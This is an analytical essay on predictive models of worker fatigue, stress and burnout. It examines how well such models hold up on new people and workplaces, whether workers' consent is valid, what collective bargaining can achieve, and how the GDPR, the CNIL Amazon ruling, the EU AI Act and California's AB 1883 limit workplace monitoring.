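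A model's accuracy can fall sharply when it is tested on new people. *Trustworthy Stress Detection from Wearable Sensor Signals for Preventive Anxiety Monitoring* cites work by Hughes and Zhang in which a stress model's reported accuracy of more than 98% collapsed once they separated the data by person. In *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection* (2025), a study of 24 people, accuracy fell from 77% to 65% when the researchers tested the model on people it hadn't seen. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 39% to 94%, so for some people the model was worse than a coin toss. An average doesn't show this variation, and nobody can tell in advance which workers the model will suit.

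A model that predicts well for new people in a test may still predict poorly in a new workplace. *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* points out that new participants in one laboratory dataset still face the same kind of stress, with the same device and labels, in conditions very different from a hospital shift. Wahyuni, Russeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic models of occupational fatigue*, reviewed 12 studies and found small samples and too little field testing. In one of those studies, Umer and colleagues followed 14 construction workers on site and found that bodily signals tracked fatigue less closely than controlled studies had suggested.

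Other studies report better results. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* used heart recordings from 127 people under six kinds of mental stress, and its models could recognise a kind left out of training. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* tested its models externally, on a separate sample that differed from the first. The models still ranked people well, with AUCs above 0.77, but slightly underestimated the risk because long absences were more common in the second sample. Their 11 predictors are well defined and easy to measure, which may partly explain why they ranked people well. However, Iwasaki and colleagues mention two earlier models for mental health absence that had looked useful but then did poorly on external validation.

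### Two sets of impressive claims

Adamopoulos, Valamontes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Workplace Hazard, Stress and Burnout Among Public Health Inspectors*, report 85 to 90% accuracy in predicting hazards, and 35% fewer workplace incidents within six months of introducing an early-warning system. But the article has an unfilled placeholder, "[total number of records]", where the size of the dataset should be, and similar gaps where it should give the number of inputs.

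The burnout results still allow a partial check. The article reports that one model had an accuracy of 87%, that 84% of its flags were correct, and that it caught 86% of burnout cases. These figures are consistent only if about 43% of the records were burnout cases, which implies a specificity of about 88%. Burnout may be that common among health inspectors, since the article cites surveys with rates of 39% and 74%. But in a workforce where 5% are burnt out, about 27% of the same model's flags would be correct.

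The 35% drop in incidents is harder to assess because the article describes no comparison group and doesn't give the number of incidents. If incidents fell from 20 to 13, for example, that would be a 35% drop, but a difference at least that large between two periods would occur by chance about 30% of the time. This study alone is not enough evidence to justify buying a system.

The review *Passive AI Detection of Stress and Burnout Among Frontline Workers* (Rana, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) is more careful, but its headline accuracy range of "75 to 95%" needs as much caution. It covers systems that use data collected without asking workers questions, such as heart rate, email and computer logs. Ten studies met the criteria, and the review tabulates nine. Two of these are reviews, one is a conceptual framework, and one tests whether AI-drafted replies to patients reduce workload. The largest,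 with 1,165 nurses, used questionnaires, which passive detection is supposed to replace. The rest include an email study of 57 employees, a smartwatch dataset of 15 people and a prototype wristband tried on five.

Rana and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and short durations, and say that performance may fall in everyday use. They also note that few studies have linked passive signals to outcomes such as absence or accidents. Many of the high accuracies are for detecting passing stress, but burnout develops over months. The review gave the five-person prototype study a quality score of 100%, so a buyer shouldn't take a high quality score as evidence that a device can predict anything.

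Hazard models need the same scrutiny. Many of them depend on cameras, and Armenteros-Cosme and colleagues warn that these work poorly in low visibility. A mine or foundry should therefore ask for tests in dust and poor light, since a model that performs well in a bright, clean hall may not perform well in those conditions.

### What to ask for before buying

None of the following requires a vendor to reveal how its model works, so trade secrecy is no reason to refuse:

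- What the label was and who supplied it. *Development of an artificial intelligence model to estimate psychiatrist-assessed mental health–related presenteeism* shows why this matters. "Presenteeism" means working while unwell and doing less as a result, but the labels were psychiatrists' ratings that nobody had verified, and the study didn't measure anyone's actual work.
- The four counts from the table above (right and wrong flags, right and wrong non-flags) at the threshold the employer would use. With these, the employer can work out how many flags would be right at its own base rate.
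- Results for people whose data played no part in training or in choosing the threshold, preferably from another organisation doing similar work.
- A comparison of predicted probabilities with what happened.
- A comparison with the simplest rule available, such as overtime above a fixed number of hours.
- Error rates for different groups of workers, since a good average can hide a model that fails one of them.

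If the answers are satisfactory, the employer can run the model for a few months without acting on its scores. The occupational health service gives the workforce a confidential questionnaire and compares the answers with the scores, while managers see neither. The number of true cases limits what this trial can show. Even with 78 cases, the 95% interval for the Taiwanese model's sensitivity runs from about 68% to 86%. A firm of 100 people with a base rate of 5% would have five cases, which is too few to judge the model's accuracy. It would have to rely on tests done elsewhere or pool its results with similar firms. If it can do neither, it shouldn't act on individual scores.

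### Signs that a model is failing

A model that worked at first can stop working when the workforce, shifts or sensors change. In the Japanese companies, the sick leave rate was 0.8% in the years used to build the model and 0.26% in the test year. The first sign is often an unexplained jump in the share of workers flagged. Wang and Chen recommend tracking calibration and the size of each tier. If calibration drifts or someone uses the model for another purpose, they recommend a formal review, recalibration, restrictions or a temporary suspension.

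The occupational health service should also offer a check to a random sample of workers without flags, because following up only the flagged workers will never reveal the cases the model misses. In Wang and Chen's low tier, a sample of 50 would contain four or five fatigued employees. If the service found 12, the model would be missing far more people than it did in testing.

Workers who fear losing overtime pay may also hide their fatigue, as Wang and Chen warn. This would corrupt both the label and inputs such as hours of sleep. If answers about sleep suddenly improve after the first flags go out, or more people leave the question blank, workers have probably stopped trusting the system.

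Acting on flags also makes the model's accuracy harder to measure, since a worker who gets a lighter workload and stays well will look like a false alarm. With a screening model, the service can avoid this by checking people before anyone acts on the flag. With a forecast, the employer has to compare sites that act on the flags with sites that don't yet.

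## Asking workers: individual consent and collective agreement

Before monitoring starts, an employer may ask workers to sign a consent form. The signature can mean a lot, as when a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel asks for a cab alarm, but it means very little if the worker had no safe way to refuse. A safe way to refuse matters most for models of fatigue and stress, because their data often comes from workers' bodies and free time, which employers have the weakest claim to monitor.

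### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if it is freely given, informed, specific and revocable. Employment makes every one of these conditions hard to meet.

Workers consent freely if they can refuse without losing anything important. In most jobs, the person asking for consent also decides on shifts, bonuses and promotions. Even without a threat, many workers will sign to be safe because they can't tell what they would lose by refusing. *The International Labour Office code of practice* (Roth, 1998) observes that people are least able to withhold consent before they are hired, and that intrusive tests mostly affect the workers with the least power to refuse.

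Informed consent requires knowing what the employer collects, what the model infers, how often it is wrong and what may happen to someone it flags. British call centres fall well short of this. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of survey respondents in telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with software that also scores the sentiment of the call. Union representatives say the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Because workers can't see the scoring criteria, they might knowingly agree to the recording but not to the scoring.

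Consent is specific if agreeing to one use doesn't count as agreeing to another. A driver who agrees to a camera because it sounds an alarm hasn't agreed to the use of its footage in a disciplinary hearing.

A worker can revoke consent and take off a wristband, but a supervisor who has already read that the worker sleeps four hours a night will still know it.

An employer can tell workers about a check without letting them refuse it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program that checks company computers every hour for AI agents that the IT department hasn't approved. If it finds one, the employee has to acknowledge a notice, and the program records the acknowledgement. The employee can't refuse the check. That may be reasonable for computer security, and nobody is calling it consent. If workers can't refuse what a consent form describes, the employer should call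 the form a notice.

### What workers need before they can agree

*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of this problem. In August 2022 the researchers recruited 15 people, including managers, AI developers, legal professionals and people with experience of union organising, from 10 organisations in the US, the UK, Canada and India. In six sessions of about 90 minutes, participants discussed an invented app called Amellio, which collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their own wellbeing. Using the app is voluntary, but managers encourage it.

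The researchers used a definition of consent from sexual health education, which adds "enthusiastic" to the four conditions above. They then showed participants three possible improvements: a clearer consent screen with separate choices for each kind of data, a conversation with a manager and a developer about the worker's concerns, and a law on employee health data.

Participants liked the separate choices but doubted that better screens would solve the problem. One felt that yes was still the expected answer in the improved version. The conversation with the manager could make matters worse, because one participant said that attending it meant "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another said they couldn't explain their objections without revealing that they were autistic. Several wanted a guarantee of no penalty for refusing, and one didn't want managers to know who had signed up.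 Participants disagreed about how coercive a request is. One thought it was fine to offer the app to all employees at once, and objected only to singling people out.

Enthusiasm was a poor test of consent at work, since some participants said they often accept data collection in exchange for something useful. They cared more about accountability and getting a benefit proportionate to what they gave up. One participant suggested that an employer who cares about workers' health could give everyone $500 to spend on it without asking how they spent it.

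The sample was small, and most participants worked in technology. All were white or Asian and highly educated. Chowdhary and colleagues caution that typical workers may see things differently. A warehouse worker on a temporary contract probably has less freedom to refuse than a software developer, so I expect the study understates the pressure to consent. Participants were also reacting to a fictional app, so the study can't show how many people would refuse a real one or what would happen to those who did.

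Later work has tried to build revocable consent into the software. *TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an application, developed in a study of wellbeing at work, with a button that pauses the most visible sensors, the camera and eye tracker. The model runs on the worker's own computer, but it makes its predictions from records of keyboard, mouse and application use, which the button as described doesn't pause. The 17 participants have so far supplied data for building the model, and people will use the application in a second phase, so there is no evidence yet on whether workers would feel free to press the button.

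In the same study, the model's average squared error was 0.78 on scales from 0 to 6, compared with 0.85 for predicting that each person would give their own usual answer. Workers would want to know this before agreeing, so an honest consent form would mention that months of activity logging reduced this error by about 8%.

### Rules that don't rely on a signature

In 1997 the International Labour Office, the secretariat of the UN's labour agency, published a non-binding code of practice on workers' personal data for governments, employers and unions to draw on. Twenty-four experts, eight each from governments, employers and workers, had examined the draft. Roth reports that the employers' experts doubted the need for a code and worried about costs, but accepted the principle of protecting workers' privacy.

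Under the code, workers may not waive their privacy rights. The ILO's commentary on the code explains that workers depend on their jobs and that the rights are fundamental. Yet the code still requires consent in some cases. Its sixth clause, *Collection of personal data*, requires an employer to get a worker's explicit consent before seeking information about them from someone else. The employer must first explain the purpose, the sources, the type of data and any consequences of refusing. A written authorisation must be in plain language and state who will disclose which data, for what purpose, and how long the authorisation is valid. Workers may also object to personality tests. An employer that asks an improper question, for example about religion, may not punish a worker for a false answer.

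These provisions are consistent if consent can only add to a worker's protections. A worker may refuse to let the employer contact a former doctor. But if the code forbids the employer to collect some information, the worker's signature doesn't make collecting it acceptable. For example, continuous monitoring is allowed only for health and safety or to protect property, regardless of what anyone has signed.

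European law reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. Employers therefore can't rely on consent for most uses of data at work. The Board's example of an exception is a film crew that wants to record in part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear are given equivalent desks elsewhere in the building and aren't penalized for refusing.

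Employers normally rely on legal grounds other than consent. They may process data they need to carry out the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages, or to meet a legal obligation, such as records of truck drivers' driving hours. They may also rely on a legitimate interest, if the processing is necessary for it and workers' interests don't outweigh it. *Ethics in Design and Implementation of Technologies for Workplace Health Promotion* (Roossien, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) says that processing is valid only to protect someone's vital interests, but that is one of six possible grounds. Health data needs a further justification, such as an employment-law duty or occupational medicine carried out under professional secrecy.

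Asking for consent that isn't needed can break the law. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined a PwC company €150,000, partly because it had given employees the impression that it was relying on their consent to process their data, when it was relying on other grounds.

Rejecting consent as a basis for monitoring doesn't necessarily reduce monitoring. If a haulier can show that a cab camera is necessary for safety, it may install one without asking the driver, who loses even the weak veto that a consent form offered. But the haulier has to justify the camera with reasons and evidence, and can't rely on a signature when the evidence is poor. This is usually better for workers, because a regulator or court can check a justification but can rarely find out how free someone felt to refuse when they signed.

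### Inferring the health of people who refused

Even if everyone really is free to refuse, a predictive model can reveal things about the people who do. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called the general problem the tyranny of the minority, since a few people who volunteer their information can make it possible to infer the same information about everybody else.

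For example, suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees volunteer to answer a questionnaire about fatigue. The company already has everyone's rosters, overtime and absences, so a developer trains a model to predict the volunteers' answers from those records, then runs it on the 700 who declined. If 20% of those 700 are exhausted, and the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, it will flag 98 of the 140 exhausted people and 112 of the 560 others. A flagged employee then has a 47% chance of being exhausted (98 / 210) and an unflagged one a 9% chance (42 / 490), so the company has learned something about the health of all 700, even though they declined to answer the questionnaire.

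Withdrawing doesn't help much either. If one volunteer withdraws and the developer retrains the model on the other 299, the model will hardly change, and it can still score that person from the roster.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues in *Predictive Privacy* (2021) that this is a violation of privacy in its own right. On this view, a prediction violates a person's privacy if it infers sensitive information about them from data about many other people, against their will or without their knowledge, and leads to decisions that affect anyone's wellbeing or freedom. This applies whether or not the prediction is correct. A worker wrongly marked as burnt out may suffer more than one marked correctly.

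Medicine depends on learning from volunteers and applying the results to others, and discovering that night work is exhausting does not wrong a night worker. Occupational health research would be almost impossible if every inference from other people's data needed permission. These are serious objections to requiring permission for every inference, but they justify only general findings. The company could use the volunteers' answers to learn which rosters exhaust people and change those rosters for everyone, without producing a health estimate for each named person who declined to give one.

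An employer that presents a scheme as voluntary should therefore run the model only on people who have agreed to be scored, and agreeing to contribute training data shouldn't count as that agreement. A model trained on volunteers may also do worse on people who refuse, because the volunteers may differ from them, for instance by being healthier or trusting management more.

In some jobs, an employer can't let dangerous drivers opt out of being scored. The employer then has to use safety to justify scoring everyone, and should stop calling the scheme voluntary.

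### A voluntary wristband with a bonus

A haulier offers its 200 drivers €50 a month to wear a wristband that records sleep and heart rate, and any driver can decline. On the form, the haulier says the data will "support driver wellbeing". Dispatchers receive a fatigue score each morning and may take a driver off a night run, which pays extra.

A driver who is behind on rent may find it hard to turn down a bonus of €600 a year. Roossien and colleagues raise this concern about Dutch health insurers that refund part of customers' fees in return for step counts, since such offers can create inequality between richer and poorer people. The haulier could also fund the bonus by holding back the next pay rise, in which case drivers without a wristband would in effect be paying for their privacy.

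Refusing may also reveal that a driver sleeps badly. Drivers who sleep well have little to lose by wearing the wristband, but those who sleep badly could lose night pay worth far more than €50. Suppose 40 of the 200 drivers are short of sleep, and 80% of the rested drivers accept but only 40% of the tired ones. Then 128 rested and 16 tired drivers wear the wristband, while 32 rested and 24 tired drivers refuse. Only 11% of the wearers are short of sleep, compared with 43% of those who refused, so a dispatcher who knows only who refused has good reason to suspect those drivers of being tired. The rested drivers who refused will notice and may start wearing the wristband to avoid suspicion, which makes the remaining refusers look even more likely to be tired. Economists call this unravelling, and it can make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

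The form fails the other conditions too. It doesn't mention the dispatchers or the night runs, so the drivers aren't informed. One signature covers sleep data, heart rate data and every later use of either. A driver who stops after six months loses the bonus, and the company keeps the data.

The haulier could fix most of these problems. It could pay the €50 to all 200 drivers whether or not they wear the wristband, which would cost €10,000 a month instead of €7,200. It could send the data only to the driver, or to the occupational health service if the driver chooses, and keep everyone in dispatch from knowing who takes part. If hardly anyone then wears the wristband, the company will have learned that its drivers took part for the money rather than the service.

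European regulators considered a similar case in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work. They accepted that an employer may give staff fitness trackers that record heartbeat and sleep, but said only the employee should have access to the health data. They thought an employer would break the law even by receiving group averages from an outside provider, partly because the data is so hard to make truly anonymous.

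### Whether this is paternalism

A driver who wants the €50 might reasonably ask why the choice concerns a regulator or a philosopher. Adults often accept risks and discomfort for money. Employers pay a premium for night shifts, which disrupt sleep, and losing sleep is surely worse for workers than having a wristband record it. Some workers also want their employer to see the data. Roossien and colleagues cite a survey in which people in physically demanding jobs said they would share sensor data with their employers to help improve working conditions, provided they kept full ownership of it. They add that workers don't always want the protection the law gives them. A ban would stop a worker from using such data to prove that a job is too heavy.

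Some workers' choices aren't really free, and overriding an unfree choice isn't paternalistic. But this argument can't apply to every worker. Almost everyone works because they need the money, and if that were enough to invalidate their choices, they couldn't validly agree to the job either.

A better reply is that each driver's decision affects the others. In the wristband example, those who accept make those who refuse look suspicious. John Stuart Mill, who generally opposed paternalism, discussed a similar problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Workers might all prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour day at the same pay, but if most worked nine hours, any individual could earn more by working ten. Once enough did, wages would adjust and everyone would be back at ten hours. Mill thought a legal limit might be justified in such a case because it would give workers what they wanted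 but couldn't achieve individually. A rule against selling sleep data to one's employer can be defended in the same way.

This argument depends on most workers wanting the rule, and someone has to ask them to find out. It also doesn't justify stopping a driver from using a device whose readings the employer never sees, since that puts no pressure on colleagues. An employer can offer such a device to anyone who wants it. When the employer does see the data, workers share an interest in the terms, and asking each of them to sign separately is a poor way to settle those terms.

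### Information, consultation and bargaining

Workers can negotiate through their representatives over things that no individual could negotiate alone. When a union turns down a monitoring system, no single worker has to explain why. Unions can also hire an expert to question the vendor. A collective agreement can restrict how the employer uses a model on any worker, including those whose health the model would infer from other people's data.

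How much influence this gives workers depends on the form it takes:

| | What the employer has to do | What happens if they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Tell representatives what it plans to install | The employer goes ahead |
| Consultation | Discuss the plan and consider their views | The employer goes ahead |
| Bargaining | Negotiate the terms with a union | The employer may go ahead or face a strike, depending on the law and existing contracts |
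| Co-determination | Obtain the works council's agreement | An outside body decides |

Works councils are bodies that employees elect to represent them within a company. According to NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, employees in Germany can elect one in any establishment with at least five workers, and the council has a right of co-decision over monitoring. If management and the council can't agree, either can turn to a conciliation board with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. Council members also have special protection against dismissal, which an individual employee asked to sign a consent form does not have.

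Under the 1997 ILO code, employers should inform and consult worker representatives before introducing electronic monitoring, but don't need the representatives' agreement.

When worker representatives are consulted matters as much as their legal rights. Pannini and Benassi found that representatives in British call centres often hear about AI tools only after management has decided to adopt them, and have little say over the effects on pay or discipline. By then, the employer may have signed a contract with the vendor, and any change will cost extra. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that representatives should take part before the purchase and can help define the problem, choose the data and agree on fairness criteria. It adds that they need training and technical support to do so. A 2021 German law makes this easier by entitling works councils to call in an expert when they have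 to assess an AI system.

With that kind of help, representatives could bargain over a model's threshold, a choice no consent form would offer a worker. In the Taiwanese fatigue model, for example, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one cuts flags from 132 to 47 but raises missed cases from 17 to 41. Workers may want the lower threshold if a flag leads to a paid rest day, but they will probably want the higher one if it leads to the loss of overtime.

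Unions and employers can also negotiate over more than privacy. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system may comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, so they want collective bargaining to cover both the introduction and the design of these systems. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare provider, has agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers' input in decisions about AI.

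### Whether consultation works

For the OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez worked with three German manufacturing firms to test consultation in an experiment. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and the researchers varied its design in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members then discussed which design they wanted. The paper reports that such consultations can lead to agreement on a design that participants believe preserves the firm's productivity gains while improving jobs.

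This result is more modest than Aloisi and De Stefano's summary suggests, because the agreement rested on the participants' own judgement of a simulated system. Nobody has shown that output held up after months of real use. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. The discussions also included works council members, who already had negotiating experience and legal rights. The result may not carry over to a firm where workers have neither.

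Research on works councils in general is mixed. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* concludes that they can raise productivity, but only under specific conditions. Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, quoted in heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, accepts that consultation sometimes slows the introduction of new systems but considers the time worthwhile. For a predictive model, some delay may be useful, since the employer can use it to run the silent trial described earlier, in which nobody acts on the scores.

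In a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the US, almost two-thirds said that their firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*. The figure doesn't show when firms consulted workers or whether doing so changed anything, and a single meeting after the purchase could count. The survey also suggests that workers have some influence even without formal rights. Outside the US, staff resistance was the second most common reason firms had not adopted such tools, after cost.

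### Where collective agreement fails

Many workers have nobody to negotiate for them. Only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union, and even in Germany there is no works council unless employees elect one. Representation also varies between industries. INCODING, a research project on AI at work, compared German manufacturing with food delivery and describes them as opposites in skill levels, power relations and employee representation. Couriers are among the workers least able to bargain over algorithms, though they could benefit most from it because they take their orders from an app all day.

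An employer without a union or works council can still let staff elect a few delegates to discuss the model. It can pay for an adviser of their choice and hold a secret ballot on the result. A secret ballot is better than collecting signatures because nobody can identify who voted no. But since the employer can ignore the delegates, it should treat a yes from them as advice and still justify the model as fully as it would have to without their approval.

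Collective agreements can also let a majority outvote the workers a model hurts most. Imagine a depot with 100 drivers where management offers everyone a raise of €40 a month in return for accepting a fatigue model. Ten of the drivers, who have sleep disorders or small children, would lose €300 a month in night pay because the model keeps flagging them. The deal would pass easily, and the drivers as a group would gain €1,000 a month (100 × €40 − 10 × €300). It is still unfair to the ten, who would each end up €260 a month worse off so that the others could have a raise.

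The simplest solution is to limit what a majority can agree to. The depot's agreement could protect the income of flagged drivers, which in this example would cost €3,000 a month, and let individuals refuse to wear a sensor at home whatever the vote. EU law also sets some limits. In December 2024, in a case about a German company that had moved employee data to cloud-based personnel software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agreement with a works council can't lower the GDPR's standards, and that courts may fully review whether the processing is necessary. Workers' representatives shouldn't have free access to individual scores, because a driver may want a colleague on the works council to know about a sleep disorder even less than a manager in another city. According to the ILO's commentary on *Individual rights*, representatives' role is important but doesn't entitle them to unlimited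 access to workers' data.

Agency workers are the easiest to leave out of a collective agreement. An agency employs them, but the host company, where they work, runs the cameras and the model. In Germany, they can vote in the host company's works council election only if their assignment lasts more than three months, so someone sent to a warehouse for the six weeks before Christmas has no vote. The host company also doesn't need to dismiss an agency worker the model flags, because it can ask the agency to send somebody else. An agreement should therefore cover everyone the model scores, whoever employs them. It should also forbid the host company from passing scores to the agency, which could otherwise deny a worker the next job because of one bad week.

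## Limiting what is collected, inferred and shared

Even a justified model can do harm if it draws on too much data or if too many people see its scores. The employer has to decide what to collect, which inferences to rule out, who sees the results, how long to keep them and whether anyone outside the company receives them. It should settle these questions before turning the system on, because people find new uses for stored data and supervisors can't be made to forget scores they have already seen.

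### Collecting only what the purpose needs

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle requires an employer to state in advance why it is collecting personal data, and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. Under data minimisation, the employer may collect only the personal data it needs for the stated purpose. This restricts little if the purpose is broad, since "improving operations" would justify collecting almost anything.

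Developers can't know which inputs help until they try them, which may justify collecting a broad range of data from a few volunteers for a few months, but not from a whole workforce indefinitely. After the trial, the developer can retrain the model with each input removed in turn, and the employer should stop collecting any input that doesn't improve predictions for new people. For example, the wellbeing model by Yu and colleagues needs only summaries of computer activity over the past hour, day and week, so an employer that adopted it would not need the study's camera and eye tracker, or a year of activity logs.

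The best-known dispute about excessive collection concerns Amazon's French warehouses, where workers carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. Amazon used the scans to calculate indicators of each worker's productivity, inactivity and quality of work. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, there were 43 quality indicators, and supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan and any interruptions. The French data protection authority, CNIL, investigated after press reports and fined the company €32 million in December 2023.

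CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the authority accepted Amazon's need for precise monitoring but found three indicators illegal. These went further than managing quality and safety required, because Amazon already had plenty of real-time data for that. Amazon defended the idle-time indicator as a way to find problems in the supply chain. SecurityWeek reported that the company nevertheless promised to switch off the speed warning and raise the idle-time limit from 10 minutes to 30.

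Amazon also appealed, and in December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that all three indicators were lawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* sets out the court's reasons:

| Indicator | What triggered it | CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stow machine gun" | Storing two items less than 1.25 seconds apart | It monitors work to the nearest second | It helps find errors and doesn't set a pace |
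| Idle time | No scans for ten minutes or more | Workers may have to justify any pause | It leaves out shorter pauses and legal breaks |
| Latency | No scans for one to ten minutes | Workers may have to justify even very short pauses | It applies only just before and after scheduled breaks |

CNIL and the court partly disagreed about the facts. CNIL described the latency indicator as constant monitoring of short pauses, while the court found that it covered only the minutes around breaks. In judging the system, CNIL emphasised the continuous pressure of monitoring every scanner task, whereas the court assessed each indicator separately and found them all proportionate.

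CNIL's approach makes more sense for predictive models because they combine their inputs. An employer can learn very little about a worker from one ten-minute pause, but a month of pauses, with the time of each, might be enough to infer a pregnancy or a bowel disease. The court took some account of this danger, since it upheld the finding that Amazon had kept its indicators for too long and left a €15 million fine in place.

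### Function creep

Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It seldom requires a plan, because a manager who has access to the data can think of a new question and answer it with little effort.

*Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases of employers collecting data on workers. Barclays, a British bank, introduced software that measured how long staff worked at their desks. At first managers saw only anonymised results, but the bank later extended the tool to track individuals. In Amazon's delivery vans, AI cameras tracked how safely people drove, and the company punished drivers for violations the software detected. Managers at an H&M site in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health, time off and family problems. A network drive accidentally exposed the notes,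 and a German regulator fined the company €35.3 million.

Gelman and colleagues also count the scanners in Amazon's French warehouses as function creep. This example is weaker because CNIL accepted that running the warehouses could justify the scanner system.

The Barclays case shows that anonymised reports are a poor safeguard when the individual records are kept, because any administrator who can change a setting can undo the anonymity. It is safer not to store individual records, or to give them to someone whom managers can't overrule. The employer should also list in writing the uses it rules out, such as setting pay or choosing whom to dismiss based on fatigue scores.

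### Inferences to rule out

Even when an employer limits a model's inputs, the same inputs can be used to infer several things about a worker. Yu and colleagues built a model that uses the same 25 inputs to estimate how rested and stressed someone is, and how good their mood is. An employer with a good reason to measure tiredness could therefore also learn about moods without collecting anything new, which is why some laws prohibit the inference itself.

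Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A call centre may use voice software to track customers' anger, but not its agents'. The Act's two main reasons are that emotion recognition is unreliable, because people express the same feeling differently across cultures and situations, and that workers have too little power to resist it.

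The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. The exception covers certified medical devices used in treatment, for example, but not general monitoring of stress. According to the guidelines, a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

Fatigue doesn't need the exception, because the Act's preamble classes it, like pain, as a physical state rather than an emotion. The preamble mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. This classification makes sense for a camera that measures eyelid closure, since anyone can check the footage and a sleeping driver may kill other people. It makes much less sense for an office "fatigue score" trained on questionnaire answers, because nobody can check the score by looking and a tired clerk rarely endangers anyone. The distinction also gives vendors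 an incentive to relabel stress products as fatigue products, so buyers should look at the training labels, which show what the model estimates.

California's AB 1883 is broader in some ways. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, whatever kind of data the tool uses. The employer also may not use one to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. The governor signed AB 1883 and three other workplace AI laws on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

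The EU and California bans therefore cover different systems. A system outside a ban may still break other laws, and some of these answers are interpretations that no court has tested:

| System | EU ban | AB 1883 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice software that scores an agent's anger | Applies | Applies |
| Software that infers mood from the wording of emails | Doesn't apply, since the wording isn't biometric data | Applies |
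| Burnout score based on rosters and activity logs | Doesn't apply, for the same reason | Unclear, since the law doesn't define "emotional state" |
| Cab camera that detects closing eyes | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Headband that reads brain waves to detect drowsiness | Doesn't apply | Applies, unless the safety clause exempts it |

The safety clause in AB 1883 is badly drafted. It permits surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as allowing any safety tool, even one that infers emotions. Barnes & Thornburg read it as allowing safety tools only if they stay outside the ban. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft clearly had the narrower meaning, because it allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotional states. A court could take the change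 as deliberate or as careless editing.

Earlier drafts of AB 1883 would also have restricted inferences about disability and religious belief, and inferences based on how a person walks, but the final version dropped these restrictions. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so how much it deters employers depends on how a court counts violations. A call centre that illegally scores 500 agents would owe up to $250,000 if each agent counts as one violation, but up to $62.5 million if each agent counts as a new violation on each of 250 working days.

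It is unclear how common emotion tracking is. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) discusses a report by Californian research and labour groups that found evidence of it, but the report's first-hand accounts come from only 25 workers. A reasonable objection to a complete ban is that supervisors read people's moods all day, and a tool that detects distress might get someone help. But a supervisor doesn't score every minute of every call and store the results. Under a ban, employers could still ask people how they are, or offer a tool whose results only the worker sees, although even that tool would need a legal check.

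### Who sees individual scores

An employer can prevent managers from seeing individual workers' scores by leaving the scores on each worker's own device, giving them to the occupational health service, or reporting only group results.

Processing data on the device gives workers the most control. The application by Yu and colleagues works this way. It shows workers their scores in broad bands (low, moderate and high) and lets them ask what change in the past hour's activities would bring a score closer to a chosen target. However, the researchers had to collect participants' records to build the model, so local prediction does not keep all the data local. The employer also often administers the work computer and may be able to read whatever is stored on it. Storing the data on a worker's own phone is safer, as is encrypting it with a key the IT department does not have.

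When someone has to act on a score, it works better for occupational health professionals to hold it. The ILO's non-binding *Technical and ethical guidelines for workers' health surveillance* (1998) call for these professionals to be independent and for individual results to be confidential. A health surveillance programme must also be needed, relevant, scientifically valid and effective. The professionals may advise managers on the health of the workforce as a whole, but employers shouldn't make them check whether absent workers are really ill. These rules suit burnout and fatigue scores well, even though the experts who adopted them in 1997 had medical examinations in mind.

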